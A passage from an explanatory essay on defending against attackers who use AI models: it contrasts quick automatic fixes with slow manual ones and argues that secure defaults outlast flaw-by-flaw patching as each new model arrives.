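| Fixes for browsers, phones and cloud services that update themselves | Fixes for equipment that someone has to update by hand |
| Safer defaults in an agent tool or app builder | Repairs to apps whose owners have stopped maintaining them |
| An automatic security audit of one small app | Replacing systems that no longer get updates |
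| Early access for a few hundred large organisations | Help for every school, clinic and small shop |
| A provider's new filter or identity check | New laws, and the staff to enforce them |

Law is the slowest of these protections. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and its main duties start more than five years later. If open-weight models trail the frontier by seven months, they could catch up at least nine times in that period. Legislation is therefore too slow to respond to individual models, but it can set lasting requirements, such as secure defaults and automatic updates, that shorten the response to each new model.

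Defenders also have to repeat the work, because each new frontier model starts another window. A team that fixes flaws one at a time may still be working through those found with the last model when the next one arrives. Removing a whole class of flaws is better where possible. An app builder that makes every customer's records private by default has to do that only once, and the default protects the salon against attackers using current or later models.
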